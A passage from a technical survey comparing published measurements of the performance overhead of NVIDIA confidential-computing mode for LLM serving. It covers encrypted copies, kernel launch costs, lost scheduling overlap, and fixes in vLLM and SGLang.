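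They guess that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned path. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode* offers a more specific explanation. For an ordinary buffer, the part of the CUDA driver that runs inside the program encrypts the data and stages it. If the program allocated the buffer with CUDA's pinned-memory functions, the driver for unified virtual memory (UVM) handles the transfer instead. UVM gives the CPU and GPU a single address space and moves pages between them as needed.

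Yang and Jog found that the UVM driver encrypts pages at only 1.3 GB/s because it relies on Linux kernel encryption functions that do not run in parallel. They studied pages that move when the GPU tries to read data that is not in its memory. Every pinned-memory result from Verma and Drean is faster than 1.3 GB/s, so pinned copies must avoid some of this delay. The forum's account explains why the two kinds of memory behave differently, but not the measured speeds.

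Sources also disagree on whether confidential mode supports pinned memory. NVIDIA's Hopper release notes list unsupported CUDA functions that use it, but add that UVM lets applications run anyway. Asad and Grunseid say that requesting pinned memory brings no benefit, and one of their patches removes the request. A reply in another forum thread, *UVM in confidential computing mode*, says only that pinned memory has "issues". Yet Verma and Drean measured its speed, as did Yang and colleagues. These accounts are consistent if a request for pinned memory succeeds but returns memory that the GPU cannot fetch from directly. The program would then run correctly but more slowly than its developer expected. NVIDIA has changed its serving program, TensorRT-LLM, to use pageable memory for some copies in confidential mode.

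### When inference moves a lot of data

Most serving avoids this overhead, because little data crosses between the CPU and GPU during decoding as long as the weights and the KV cache fit in GPU memory. *PipeLLM* found similar latency with and without confidential computing on an H100 when request rates were low enough to keep everything on the GPU. According to NVIDIA, workloads that depend on sending inputs to the GPU slow down if keeping the GPU busy takes more bandwidth than encrypted transfer can supply.

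Yin and Wang measured the time to first token when Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, restored about 1.1 GiB of KV cache from CPU memory for each request. On a B300, it rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, an increase of 131%. The RTX PRO 6000 was slower overall, but its increase was only 43%.

Lower bandwidth explains only a small part of the B300's added delay. Moving 1.1 GiB takes about 21 milliseconds at 55.5 GB/s and 105 milliseconds at 11.3 GB/s, a difference of 84 milliseconds, but the measured delay grew by 530 milliseconds. Yin and Wang attribute the rest to contention between the large copies and the small copies vLLM makes at each decoding step, because the channel handles only one copy at a time. As evidence, they report that turning off vLLM's early preparation of the next step reduced the delay to 413 milliseconds. The remaining gap from the unprotected figure is smaller than the expected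 84 milliseconds, so some of the copying must have overlapped with other work, or less data crossed than the size of the cache suggests.

vLLM's default policy copied far more cache to the CPU than it brought back. On the RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang changed the setting so that vLLM saved only blocks that had appeared at least twice. The amount copied to the CPU fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

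Not all of this large improvement comes from removing the overhead of confidential computing. If the 43% increase comes from the same test, the unprotected server took about 1,130 milliseconds under the default policy, more than twice as long as the confidential server under the new one. The setting would probably speed up an unprotected server as well. However, vLLM must recompute any block it did not save, so the setting suits workloads in which few prompts repeat.

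Some large services also run prefill and decode on separate servers and send the KV cache from one to the other. Normally a network card can read GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the cache has to pass through the CPU and a bounce buffer on each server. They did not measure the overhead.

**Keeping weights in CPU memory.** The largest losses occur when a model does not fit on the GPU and its weights have to be copied there repeatedly. *PipeLLM* ran OPT-66B, an older model that needs about 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. It used FlexGen, a program that keeps some layers in CPU memory and copies each one to the GPU when it is needed. In tests with OPT-66B and a compressed version of OPT-175B, confidential mode cut throughput by 82.8–88.2%. FlexGen's PCIe bandwidth fell from about 64 GB/s to about 6 GB/s. That drop would cut throughput by 91%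 if copying took up all of the running time, so FlexGen was spending nearly all its time waiting for copies.

Confidential mode also slows serving when whole models are swapped in and out of GPU memory. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by serving several models from one H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by about 31–41%. The GPU also computes between swaps, which is probably why the loss is smaller than FlexGen's.

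### Encrypting before the GPU asks

In the standard design, a CPU core encrypts data as part of the copy call, after the GPU requests it, so the GPU may sit idle until the data arrives. *PipeLLM*, from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Northeastern University, describes a system that predicts what data the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is still computing.

The system can predict transfers because serving programs move data in regular patterns. FlexGen loads the same layers in the same order on every pass. When vLLM runs out of memory, it swaps out the KV caches of whole requests and usually restores the most recent one first. The system can also recognize these transfers by size, since they are usually larger than 128 KB and other copies are usually smaller than 8 KB.

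Choosing the initialization vector (IV) is harder because it depends on the transfer count. Data encrypted for transfer number 50 is valid only as transfer 50, and the system cannot predict exactly how many small copies will come first. It therefore encrypts for a slightly later number than its estimate. If the count is still below the chosen number when the GPU requests the data, the system sends one-byte dummy transfers until the two match. It can also reorder copies within a batch. If the count has already passed the chosen number, the system has to discard the ciphertext and encrypt the data again.

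The data might also change after the system has encrypted it. To catch this, the system removes the program's permission to write to that memory, so any attempt to change the data triggers a fault, which signals that the ciphertext is out of date. For copies from the GPU, the system lets the program continue and decrypts the data afterwards, intervening if the program tries to read the data before it is decrypted.

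| Workload on one H100 | Loss in confidential mode | Loss with early encryption |
|---|---|---|
| FlexGen, weights partly in CPU memory | 82.8–88.2% | under 19.6% |
| vLLM, OPT-30B, swapping KV cache | 33.3–52.8% | 5.2–14.2% |

Getting every prediction of the transfer order wrong reduced performance by only 8.3% in one vLLM test, because the system could still use most of the ciphertext after sending dummy transfers. With one thread for encryption and one for decryption, the system also outperformed a version with four threads and no early encryption. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 40 GB/s limit on copying.

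The system leaks some information. The host can see the dummy transfers, which reveal that the server is swapping data and how often the predictions fail. The researchers say the security implications are unclear. They also considered encrypting the weights once and sending the same copy every time, which would avoid repeated encryption. They rejected this for current GPUs because the host could recognize repeated data and might be able to replay old messages.

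Yin and Wang instead argue that the bottleneck is the channel, which handles one copy at a time, so software should send fewer copies rather than try to overlap them. Early encryption helps when large copies are unavoidable, as with FlexGen, while better scheduling helps when copies are frequent or unnecessary. GPUs with more memory reduce the need for either. OPT-66B, for example, would fit on a single B300.

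Yang and Jog address the IV problem by having the GPU store a separate IV for each page in its protected memory, so the CPU can encrypt pages in any order without guessing a transfer's place in the sequence. The CPU encrypts them when the UVM driver would otherwise be idle. In simulation, programs ran 2.22 times as fast on average as under ordinary confidential mode, and up to 3.13 times as fast. The design requires changes to the GPU, so operators cannot use it on existing hardware. TEE-IO would go further and remove the bounce buffer.

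## Kernel launches and lost overlap during decoding

A model that fits in GPU memory moves only a few kilobytes per token between the CPU and GPU, so slow bulk copying hardly affects it. It can still lose a third of its speed in confidential mode. Two sources of delay account for most of this loss, and published explanations often fail to distinguish between them.

- **Launch cost** is the extra time the CPU needs to send each kernel launch. It grows with the number of launches in a decoding step.
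- **Lost overlap** is the time the GPU sits idle because a copy that should run in the background holds up the CPU thread that prepares the next step. It depends on when the program makes the copy and how much CPU work has to wait for it.

CUDA graphs reduce the launch overhead but do not stop a copy from blocking. Recovering the overlap requires changing the serving program's scheduler, which decides what the GPU does next.

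### The decoding loop with and without a blocked copy

In each decoding step, the GPU selects a new token for every request. The next step needs those tokens as input, but they are already in GPU memory, so the GPU can start immediately if the CPU has already launched the work. The CPU needs its own copy of the tokens only to send text to users and check whether any answer has finished. Serving programs therefore prepare the next step while the GPU runs the current one. vLLM calls this asynchronous scheduling, and SGLang calls it overlap scheduling.

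The method relies on a CUDA function, `cudaMemcpyAsync`, that normally adds a copy to the GPU's queue and returns immediately. In confidential mode, the tokens come back through the bounce buffer and the CPU must decrypt them. Verma and Drean explain that the function can then block the CPU thread until the copy finishes. The copy cannot start until the GPU has produced the tokens, so the thread waits through the rest of the step and begins preparing the next one only when the GPU has run out of work.

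```
Copy runs in the background
CPU  launch 1 | queue copy 1, prepare 2, launch 2 | read token 1, prepare 3, launch 3 |
GPU           | step 1                            | step 2                            | step 3

Copy blocks the CPU thread
CPU  launch 1 | blocked in copy 1                 | read token 1, prepare 2, launch 2 | blocked in copy 2
GPU           | step 1                            | idle                              | step 2
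```

The copy is only about 512 bytes per step for 128 requests, according to Yin and Wang, but the GPU then sits idle while the CPU does preparation that would otherwise have overlapped with step 1.

### What one launch costs

Asad and Grunseid measured kernel launches on a B200 with a small CUDA program that uses no serving software. Verma and Drean ran a similar test on a B300, once launching many kernels in a row and once waiting for each to finish.

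| Test | Unprotected | Confidential | Added time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, one launch (Asad and Grunseid) | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 12 µs | 4.6× |
| B300, launches in a row (Verma and Drean) | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 19 µs | 3.5× |
| B300, launch and wait (Verma and Drean) | 14 µs | 55 µs | 41 µs | 3.9× |

Asad and Grunseid report 3.5×, which is the added time divided by the original time, so the total is about 4.5 times the original. In their test, a wait with no launch took 1.62 µs unprotected and 1.67 µs in confidential mode, so the added time comes from sending the command.

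Launches slow down less on Hopper. Verma and Drean found slowdown ratios of about 2.0 and 2.6 for the same two tests. On an H100, Yang and colleagues measured an average ratio of 1.42 across a set of ordinary GPU programs, with a maximum of 5.31 for a program that made only ten launches. That program's ratio may be so high because the first launch of a new kernel takes far longer than later ones. The kernels themselves ran only 0.48% longer.

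The overhead per launch also rises when a Blackwell GPU is part of a multi-GPU confidential VM. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch in eight-GPU mode, twice their single-GPU figure. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled between one GPU and two on Blackwell but stayed about the same on Hopper, and they have no explanation for the increase.

The cause of the longer launches is not settled. Asad and Grunseid, citing Gu and colleagues, attribute the delay to an encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor on the GPU. But Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel-mode driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs inside the operating system. CUDA manages launches mainly through the user-mode driver, a closed-source component that runs inside the program. The user-mode driver requests keys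 for the copy engines and for a separate security processor, SEC2. Gu and colleagues infer that a security engine such as SEC2 fetches each kernel's arguments and launch settings and decrypts them in protected memory.

Some evidence does point to the kernel-mode driver. Asad and Grunseid traced calls into it on the command path, and Yang and colleagues did the same for a launch on the H100. Yang and colleagues also saw added hypercalls (requests from the VM to the hypervisor) and functions that allocate shared memory for a bounce buffer. However, they traced only one launch, and a first launch may involve set-up that later ones skip. Verma and Drean report that most of the added time comes from set-up before the encryption. If so, faster encryption would barely help, and NVIDIA might be able to reduce the delay by changing its driver.

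### Can the launch count predict the slowdown?

Asad and Grunseid propose a simple formula for the time that confidential mode adds to each decoding step:

added time per step = launches per step × 12 µs

They apply it to Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, running in vLLM on one B200 with a batch of eight. The model generates 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 in confidential mode. At eight tokens per step, a step takes 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 milliseconds in confidential mode. The 2.28-millisecond difference would correspond to about 185 launches.

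Asad and Grunseid say this exactly matches the number of launches vLLM makes per step. But they calculated the 185 from the speed difference and report no separate count, so the match does not test the formula.

Their synthetic decoding step is a better test because they know how many launches it contains. They ran it in eager mode, where the CPU sends each launch separately, and again as a single CUDA graph.

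| Synthetic step, 181 launches | Unprotected | Confidential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41× |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04× |

The formula predicts that confidential mode will add about 2.2 milliseconds in eager mode. It added 3.7, which is 1.7 times as much.

The formula also assumes that the CPU cannot send launches while the GPU is busy with earlier ones. Without protection, however, most of the launching must have overlapped with GPU work, because 181 launches at 3.45 µs take about 620 µs of CPU time and combining them into a graph saved only 144 µs. In confidential mode, 181 launches at 15.7 µs would take 2.8 ms, slightly longer than the GPU's work, so with the same overlap the step should have taken around 3 ms. It took 6.4 ms, or 35 µs per launch. The launches in this step were probably slower than in the simple test, perhaps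 because they started matrix multiplications with more arguments to send.

A smaller experiment fits the formula better. Asad and Grunseid timed a loop that ran eight short kernels and then selected a token, apparently in confidential mode. Each step took 172.6 µs in eager mode and 45.2 µs as a graph. Replacing nine launches with one therefore saved about 16 µs per launch removed, close to the measured 15.7 µs. The formula seems to work when kernels are so short that the GPU is always waiting for the next launch. For a real model, 12 µs is a rough guide to the time a launch takes, and the number of launches alone does not determine how much slower a step will be.

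### CUDA graphs

Kernel launches also slow decoding on ordinary servers, particularly those with fast GPUs. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-request decoding without confidential mode and found that CUDA graphs cut a step from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds on an H100 and from 64.48 to 62.50 on an L4, a much slower GPU. Each launch took about 30 µs of CPU time on both machines, but kernels ran for about 10 µs on the H100 and about 200 µs on the L4, so the L4 was still running one kernel while the CPU launched the next.

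Confidential mode slows each kernel launch, so CUDA graphs help more when it is on. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test of Qwen3.5-9B, graphs raised throughput from 246 to 1,772 tokens per second (7.2 times) with confidential mode off, and from 127 to 1,179 (9.3 times) with it on. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM in eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decoding overhead.

With graphs alone, most servers can expect more overhead than the 4% in the synthetic test, because that test recorded the whole step as one graph. vLLM normally splits the graph at every attention layer, so the CPU still sends a series of commands per step. SGLang can also use graphs for prefill. On a 120-billion-parameter model with 16 concurrent requests, Asad and Grunseid found that this cut the time to first token from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds without protection and from 1,114 to 380 with it. The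 reduction was nearly the same in both modes, so graphs made prefill faster in this test but did little to reduce the overhead of protection.

Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, tested vLLM and SGLang with `torch.compile`, a PyTorch tool that fuses several kernels into one. With confidential mode off, it raised throughput in both programs. With confidential mode on, SGLang's combination of static graphs and exhaustive kernel tuning made performance worse. The unreliable GPU timers in this mode could explain the result, but so could the graphs themselves. In their H100 tests, Yang and colleagues found that fusing everything into a single kernel was not the fastest choice, because that kernel's first launch was so slow.

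### The cost of losing overlap

Asad and Grunseid's clearest example of lost overlap is Qwen3-8B running in SGLang on one B200, with overlap scheduling on and no confidential-mode patches.

| Concurrent requests | Unprotected (tokens/s) | Confidential (tokens/s) | Loss | GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% | 67% → 52% |
| 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% | 69% → 57% |
| 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% | 74% → 57% |

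At 64 requests, the time per output token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds and the time to first token from 259 to 409.

The loss grew with batch size, whereas a fixed launch overhead should matter less as each step takes longer. Dividing the number of requests by the throughput gives an added time per step of about 2.2 milliseconds at 16 requests and 3.7 at 64. Lost overlap would produce this pattern, because a larger batch gives the CPU more tokens to process and more requests to schedule, and none of that work overlaps with the GPU's any longer.

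Asad and Grunseid compare this result with Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which lost only 1.7–2.8% on the same type of GPU. Some of Nemotron's layers carry a running state from one step to the next, so SGLang turns overlap scheduling off for it, with or without protection. The measured loss therefore excludes any slowdown from losing overlap. Asad and Grunseid describe the two results as "two very different taxes set by one framework setting", but the models differ as well. At 64 requests, a decoding step takes about 22 milliseconds on Nemotron, four times as long as on Qwen3-8B, so the same added delay would be a much smaller percentage of the step.

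Absolute times allow a fairer comparison. Confidential mode added 0.33, 0.35 and 0.36 milliseconds per token to Nemotron at 16, 32 and 64 requests. Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining added time to a fixed encryption set-up of about 11 µs, but the measured increase is about thirty times larger. Yin and Wang measured a similar increase of 0.36 milliseconds with a different model in vLLM on a B300, when both the protected and unprotected servers ran without overlap. These are single runs, and the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, they suggest that confidential mode adds roughly a third of a millisecond per step on a server using CUDA graphs, apart from any lost overlap. Lost overlap would then account for about 2.4 of the 2.8 milliseconds added to Qwen3-8B at 64 requests.

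A patched SGLang removed almost all of this slowdown in Asad and Grunseid's tests. With Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, the loss was within 0.6% at every concurrency from 1 to 32. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Larger models tend to lose less anyway, so a test in which the patches cut time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds is better evidence of how they would affect Qwen3-8B. Asad and Grunseid do not name the model in that test, but both times are close to Qwen3-8B's 8.28 and 5.48, so it was probably the same model or one of similar speed.

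### Phala's case against launches

Yin and Wang looked for the cause of a slowdown in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, running in vLLM with 128 concurrent requests on one B300. Throughput fell 26%, from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second, and the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. They used PyTorch's profiler, which records how long the CPU spends in each function, and grouped the copies by the function that made them.

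| Type of copy | Calls | Unprotected average | Confidential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate new memory, then copy to the GPU | 1,138 | 31.7 µs | 1,389 µs |
| Copy into memory already allocated | 2,628 | 25.1 µs | 31.0 µs |
| Prepare inputs from pinned memory | 260 | 18.2 µs | 18.4 µs |
| Copies in the attention layers | 192 | 27.0 µs | 27.8 µs |

The 1,138 allocate-and-copy calls took 44 times as long in confidential mode, which added 1,545 of the 1,561 milliseconds of total slowdown. vLLM makes six of these calls per step to send small lists of positions and sampling settings to the GPU, so the profile covers about 190 steps. The calls therefore added roughly 8.1 milliseconds per step, close to the 8.7-millisecond increase in time per token.

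The profiler recorded the lost time in these calls, but they may not have caused it, because a profiler attributes waiting time to whichever function is waiting. The average of 1,389 µs is also about four times the 330 µs that Yin and Wang give as the fixed time for a crossing, which suggests that much of it was spent waiting for other work. Their experiments support this, since only a change of schedule made a large difference. Reusing pinned memory, instead of having vLLM allocate it each time, increased the time per token by 0.7 milliseconds. Combining two of the small copies into one saved 1.0 millisecond, and no other change to the copies saved more.

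Yin and Wang reject launch cost as an explanation. This conflicts with Asad and Grunseid, who attribute the vLLM slowdown on Qwen3.5-9B entirely to launches. Yin and Wang give two reasons:

- Their chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications ran at almost the same speed in both modes. But the CPU starts the whole chain with one command, so the test cannot detect a higher cost per launch.
- Tests in eager mode slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally. That would be good evidence, but they publish no figures for it, and it contradicts the vLLM eager-mode results from both of the other Blackwell studies.

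One of their failed patches is stronger evidence. They recorded the full decoding step as one CUDA graph instead of in pieces, which should have removed most of the remaining launches, but the time per token increased slightly. Launches therefore cannot have been the main problem for this model and batch size.

The difference in workload may explain part of the disagreement. By Asad and Grunseid's formula, 185 launches add about 2.3 milliseconds to a step. Qwen3.6-27B has more than 20 milliseconds of GPU work per step at this batch size, so the CPU could send those launches while the GPU was busy. Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests has less than 5 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid also explain the Qwen3.5-9B slowdown inconsistently. They first attribute all 2.28 milliseconds to launches, but later cite the slowdown as typical of a serving program whose copies block. If blocked copies caused part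 of it, there must be fewer than 185 launches, or each must add less time.

An experiment could settle this by running one model on one GPU with full graphs and with piecewise graphs, each with the copy back to the CPU on the main thread and then on a separate one. The experimenters would need to count launches directly and repeat the test at several batch sizes. If launches cause the loss, it should grow with their number and hardly change when the copy moves to another thread.

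Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours kernel launches as the main source of overhead in eager mode, and blocking copies once a server uses CUDA graphs at high concurrency. For small models with few requests, both probably matter. NVIDIA says launch delay is often a larger factor than reduced copy bandwidth and separately lists a fix for blocking copies, which is consistent with both causes.

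### Why asynchronous scheduling can become harmful

Yin and Wang tested Qwen3.6-27B with 128 requests on the B300 in confidential mode and found that asynchronous scheduling was slower than synchronous scheduling, in which the CPU finishes with one step before preparing the next. If confidential mode only removed the benefit of overlap, the two would be about equally fast.

| Schedule | Unprotected | Confidential |
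|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous (default) | 4,522 tokens/s, 23.64 ms per token | 3,550 tokens/s, 31.10 ms per token |
| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s, 26.56 ms per token | 4,104 tokens/s, 26.92 ms per token |

Asynchronous scheduling shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds without protection and lengthened it by about 4 with protection. Yin and Wang explain that it puts several copies in progress at once, but the secure channel handles them one at a time. vLLM still has to set up and coordinate separate streams, but no longer gains any overlap. This probably also explains the profile. Under the asynchronous schedule, vLLM sends the small inputs for the next step while the GPU is still busy and another copy is pending, so a blocking call may wait a long time. Under the synchronous schedule, the earlier work has finished, so the copies can proceed without waiting.

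Turning off asynchronous scheduling with a single command-line option, `--no-async-scheduling`, recovered 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost, or 57%. Most of the remaining loss comes from giving up overlap, which would also slow an unprotected server. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, the same option raised confidential throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second. Yin and Wang estimate that about 5% overhead remained.

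The slowdown from asynchronous scheduling varies with the load and between runs. At 128 requests, synchronous scheduling was 16% faster in the first set of tests but only 6% faster in the second. At 512 requests in the second set, the two schedules tied at about 5,000 tokens per second. They also nearly tied on an H200 in confidential mode, at 3,106 and 3,133 tokens per second. Turning asynchronous scheduling off is worth testing on a confidential vLLM server, particularly a Blackwell one, but the gain may be small.

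### Moving the copy to a worker thread

A better fix keeps the overlap by having the serving program run the copy on a second CPU thread, called a worker. The copy still blocks the worker, but the main thread can go on preparing and launching the next step. This works even in Python, which normally lets only one thread run at a time, because a thread releases Python's lock while it waits inside a CUDA call.

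Yin and Wang added a worker thread to vLLM with a patch of about 30 lines and tested it on the B300.

| Concurrent requests | Confidential, default | Confidential, synchronous | Confidential, worker thread | Unprotected, default | Share of gap closed by worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 | 3,856 | 3,942 | 4,653 | 31% |
| 256 | not reported | 4,766 | 5,073 | not reported | unknown |
| 512 | 5,026 | 5,004 | 5,518 | 6,020 | 49% |

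(Throughput in tokens per second.)

With the worker thread, the confidential server's throughput at 512 requests was 5,518, or 92% of the unprotected server's 6,020. The default confidential server already reached 83%, so the patch closed about half of the gap, a useful gain for 30 lines of code. Yin and Wang mistakenly describe the 92% in their abstract as the share of the gap recovered. Phala's summary more accurately puts the result within 8.3% of the unprotected server. Yin and Wang could not repeat the B300 test before they returned the hardware, but a version of the patch on an H200 raised confidential throughput by 6–7% at 64 to 512 requests.

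Asad and Grunseid recovered nearly all of the loss in SGLang, while Yin and Wang recovered half or less in vLLM. One likely reason is that the vLLM patch gives the worker thread only the copying of finished tokens from the GPU to the CPU. The slow calls in Yin and Wang's profile copied inputs to the GPU, and those stayed on the main thread. Asad and Grunseid also changed how SGLang allocates memory and times its kernels. Neither study tested each change separately on the same model, so the worker thread's own contribution is unclear.

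### Which serving programs have the fix

In June 2026, Verma and Drean reported that TensorRT-LLM and SGLang had moved the copy to a worker thread and that vLLM had not. That month, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the change was not yet standard in released versions. Both reports can be right, because the fix existed in development code before it was released. Verma and Drean tested a development build of SGLang and a release candidate of TensorRT-LLM, version 1.3.0rc18. NVIDIA benchmarked SGLang 0.5.12 with a patch, pull request 28251. Asad and Grunseid tested the later SGLang 0.5.13 without the patch and still lost 34–39% on Qwen3-8B.

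SGLang operators should therefore check that their version includes that pull request before expecting low overhead. In mid-2026, the remedies for vLLM were the synchronous option and experimental patches. Verma and Drean say their early work on vLLM reduced Gemma's overhead by 40% in some experiments. They also expect NVIDIA to move some of these fixes into its driver, which would help every serving program without code changes.

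### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by using a fast method, often a small draft model, to guess several tokens ahead, then checking all the guesses in one pass of the main model. When most guesses are right, each pass yields several tokens. Verma and Drean explain that the method also adds round trips between the CPU and GPU, and each trip takes longer in confidential mode.

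Verma and Drean found that turning on speculative decoding raised the overhead of confidential mode on a single Blackwell GPU from about 21–26% to about 70%. If these figures are increases in the time per token, like most of their decoding results, the 70% equals a 41% loss of throughput. Yin and Wang tested GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with built-in speculative decoding, on a B300. Confidential mode slowed it by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42 depending on concurrency, a throughput loss of 23–59%, and the loss was greatest with a single request. They did not run the same model with speculation off, so only Verma and Drean's result isolates the effect of speculation.

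Speculative decoding can still be worthwhile despite a high overhead, because it starts from a faster baseline. If Verma and Drean's figures are increases in time per token, confidential mode multiplies that time by about 1.7 with speculation and 1.24 without it. Speculation would then have to speed up an unprotected server by a factor of about 1.4 to break even in confidential mode. If it doubled unprotected speed, it would still make the confidential server about 1.45 times as fast. Operators should compare decoding with and without speculation while protection is on, since a test on an unprotected server will overstate the gain.

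### Energy per token

Confidential mode increased GPU energy use per token by about 29% in the Qwen3-8B test at 64 requests. GPU power fell by 21%, from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell by 39%. Dividing power by throughput gives 0.062 joules per token without confidential mode and 0.080 with it. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode does not affect energy use, because the GPU never draws more power and sometimes draws less, but this reasoning omits the extra time a slower server takes to produce the same text.

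Nemotron, which lost little speed, used about the same energy per token in both modes, from 2.8% less in confidential mode at 16 requests to 0.4% more at 32. The extra energy therefore comes from the GPU idling between steps, and restoring overlap should remove most of it.

These figures cover only the GPU. The CPUs, memory and fans also run for longer per token. If their power draw stayed constant, their energy per token in the Qwen3-8B test would have risen by 64%.

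## Inference on a single Hopper GPU: batch size, model size and prompt length

Confidential mode adds time to every decoding step, and the same delay matters more when the step is short. If a step takes time t without protection and confidential mode adds a fixed time c, then

increase in time per token: R = c / t

loss in throughput: L = c / (t + c)

If confidential mode adds a fixed time c of 0.7 milliseconds to each step, a 7-millisecond step takes 10% longer and a 70-millisecond step takes 1% longer. Most studies of Hopper rely on some version of this amortization argument. It implies that the percentage overhead should be lower for larger models, larger batches and longer prompts, although a longer prompt lengthens decoding steps only slightly, through the larger KV cache.

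Subtracting the unprotected time per token from the confidential time gives c, which should stay roughly constant as t changes. The tests below keep one model in GPU memory throughout, unlike the model-swapping tests by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues.

### One request at a time

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early study by Phala, Fudan University and io.net, tested three models in vLLM 0.5.4 on an H100 NVL and an H200 NVL, with prompts from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The table shows the loss in decoding speed with a single request, grouped by the combined length of prompt and answer. The last two columns convert the study's overall rates into times.

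| GPU and model | Up to 100 tokens | Up to 500 tokens | 501–1,500 tokens | Unprotected time per token | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.16% | 6.90% | 6.65% | 7.6 ms | 0.56 ms |
| H100, Phi-3-14B | 5.05% | 4.53% | 4.49% | 14.3 ms | 0.69 ms |
| H100, Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit) | 0.34% | −0.16% | −0.30% | 403 ms | −0.5 ms |
| H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.85% | 8.93% | 8.66% | 7.5 ms | 0.73 ms |
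| H200, Phi-3-14B | 5.74% | 6.23% | 6.35% | 13.7 ms | 0.91 ms |
| H200, Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit) | 2.39% | 2.32% | 2.24% | 240 ms | 5.6 ms |

The abstract gives an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and nearly zero for larger models and longer sequences. The 8B and 14B results fit the formula fairly well. On each GPU, the 14B model's steps take almost twice as long as the 8B model's, but the added time is only about a quarter greater, so the percentage overhead is lower.

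The near-zero result for the 70B model is much weaker evidence. At 16 bits per weight, the model needs about 140 GB, which is too much for the 94 GB H100 and leaves no room for a KV cache on the 141 GB H200. Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed the weights to 4 bits, or about 35 GB, with the bitsandbytes library. An H100 NVL can read 35 GB in about 9 milliseconds, but each token took 403 milliseconds. Almost any fixed delay would be negligible in a step that slow. If the compressed model had used the GPU's memory bandwidth as well as the 8B model did, a step would have taken around 17 milliseconds, and an added 0.7 milliseconds would have been an overhead of about 4%.

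The H200 result for the same model also conflicts with a fixed c, because confidential mode added 5.6 milliseconds per token. The compressed model may need many extra kernel launches to unpack its weights, and each launch takes longer in confidential mode. But the H100 shows no such increase, so noise could also be responsible.

Sequence length made little difference in these tests. On the H100, the 8B model's loss fell by half a percentage point between the shortest and longest groups, and on the H200, the 14B model's loss rose slightly. The formula predicts a small effect, since the 8B model's unprotected steps were only 4% longer in the longest group.

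The paper's "inter-token latency" figures evidently show the time to generate a whole answer, not the time between tokens. They start at 1.55 seconds for a model that produces 132 tokens per second, which is long enough to generate about 200 tokens.

### Prompt length and the first token

Prompt length should matter more for the time to first token. Schambach and colleagues tested this on an H200 NVL with Llama-3.1-8B, sending one request at a time. Confidential mode increased the time to first token by 38.3% for a 32-token prompt and by 11.2% for a 1,024-token prompt. If confidential mode adds the same amount of time to both, the longer prompt takes 3.4 times as long to process without it, despite having 32 times as many tokens. That is plausible because the GPU has to read all the weights even for a very short prompt.

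The fixed part of the overhead is larger in prefill than in decoding. Zhu and colleagues found that prefill time rose from 24.2 to 28.8 milliseconds for the 8B model on the H100 and from 46.3 to 54.6 milliseconds for the 14B model. These increases of 4.6 and 8.3 milliseconds are roughly ten times the increase per decoding step, probably because vLLM sent the prefill kernels one by one instead of as a CUDA graph. A service that reads short prompts and returns very short answers, such as a classifier, will therefore have more overhead than decoding speeds suggest.

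*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Stanford researchers Biderman, Narayan and Ré, reports the lowest overhead for long prompts. The researchers built a private chat system on a confidential H100 rented from Azure. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, confidential mode added less than 1% to latency. This test used both a large model and a long prompt, so it does not separate their effects. The long prompt may not have been necessary for low overhead, because a 32B model in another of their tests lost only 0.3% of its request throughput with 256-token prompts. However, their single-request tests do show the overhead falling as prompts grow.

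### Batch size

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2-7B in vLLM 0.8.5 on an H100 NVL with varying batch sizes and prompt lengths. The throughput loss ranged between 4.4% and 7.5% and shrank as either increased, which they attribute to amortization. If confidential computing adds a fixed time to each step, steps would have to become about 1.8 times as long to produce this decline, which is a modest increase for a wide range of batch sizes.

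Zhu and colleagues compared a single request with a full server, where vLLM set the batch size automatically. On the H100, a full batch cut the performance loss from 6.85% to 3.22% for the 8B model and from 4.58% to 2.31% for the 14B model. On the H200, the 8B model's loss fell only from 8.84% to 7.55%, and the 14B model's rose from 6.24% to 7.41%.

Biderman and colleagues also found that, across batch sizes from 1 to 128, overheads increased significantly at 32 and above. They give no cause. They point out that interactive chat seldom uses such large batches, but busy commercial servers often do.

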